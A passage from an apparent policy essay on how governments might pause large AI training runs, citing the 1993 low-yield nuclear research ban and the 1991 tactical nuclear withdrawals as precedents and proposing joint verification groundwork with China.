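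Congress can bind the executive through the defence budget, as it did in 1993 when it barred research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons. The ban covered the government's own weapons laboratories and lasted ten years, until Congress repealed it. A similar clause could forbid spending on any military training run above a set size. It would cover classified projects too, since members of the relevant committees can see those projects' budgets.

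Lifland's idea of stopping first and negotiating afterwards also has some precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But the two countries never agreed on inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises. Bush also gave up weapons that his commanders had little further use for, whereas Stanley wants the Pentagon to integrate more AI.

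Governments could do some of the groundwork for a pause before agreeing to one. IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability. A military could volunteer one of its own unclassified clusters to test the monitoring equipment. Its engineers would learn what the equipment reveals before anyone asked to attach it to a classified cluster.
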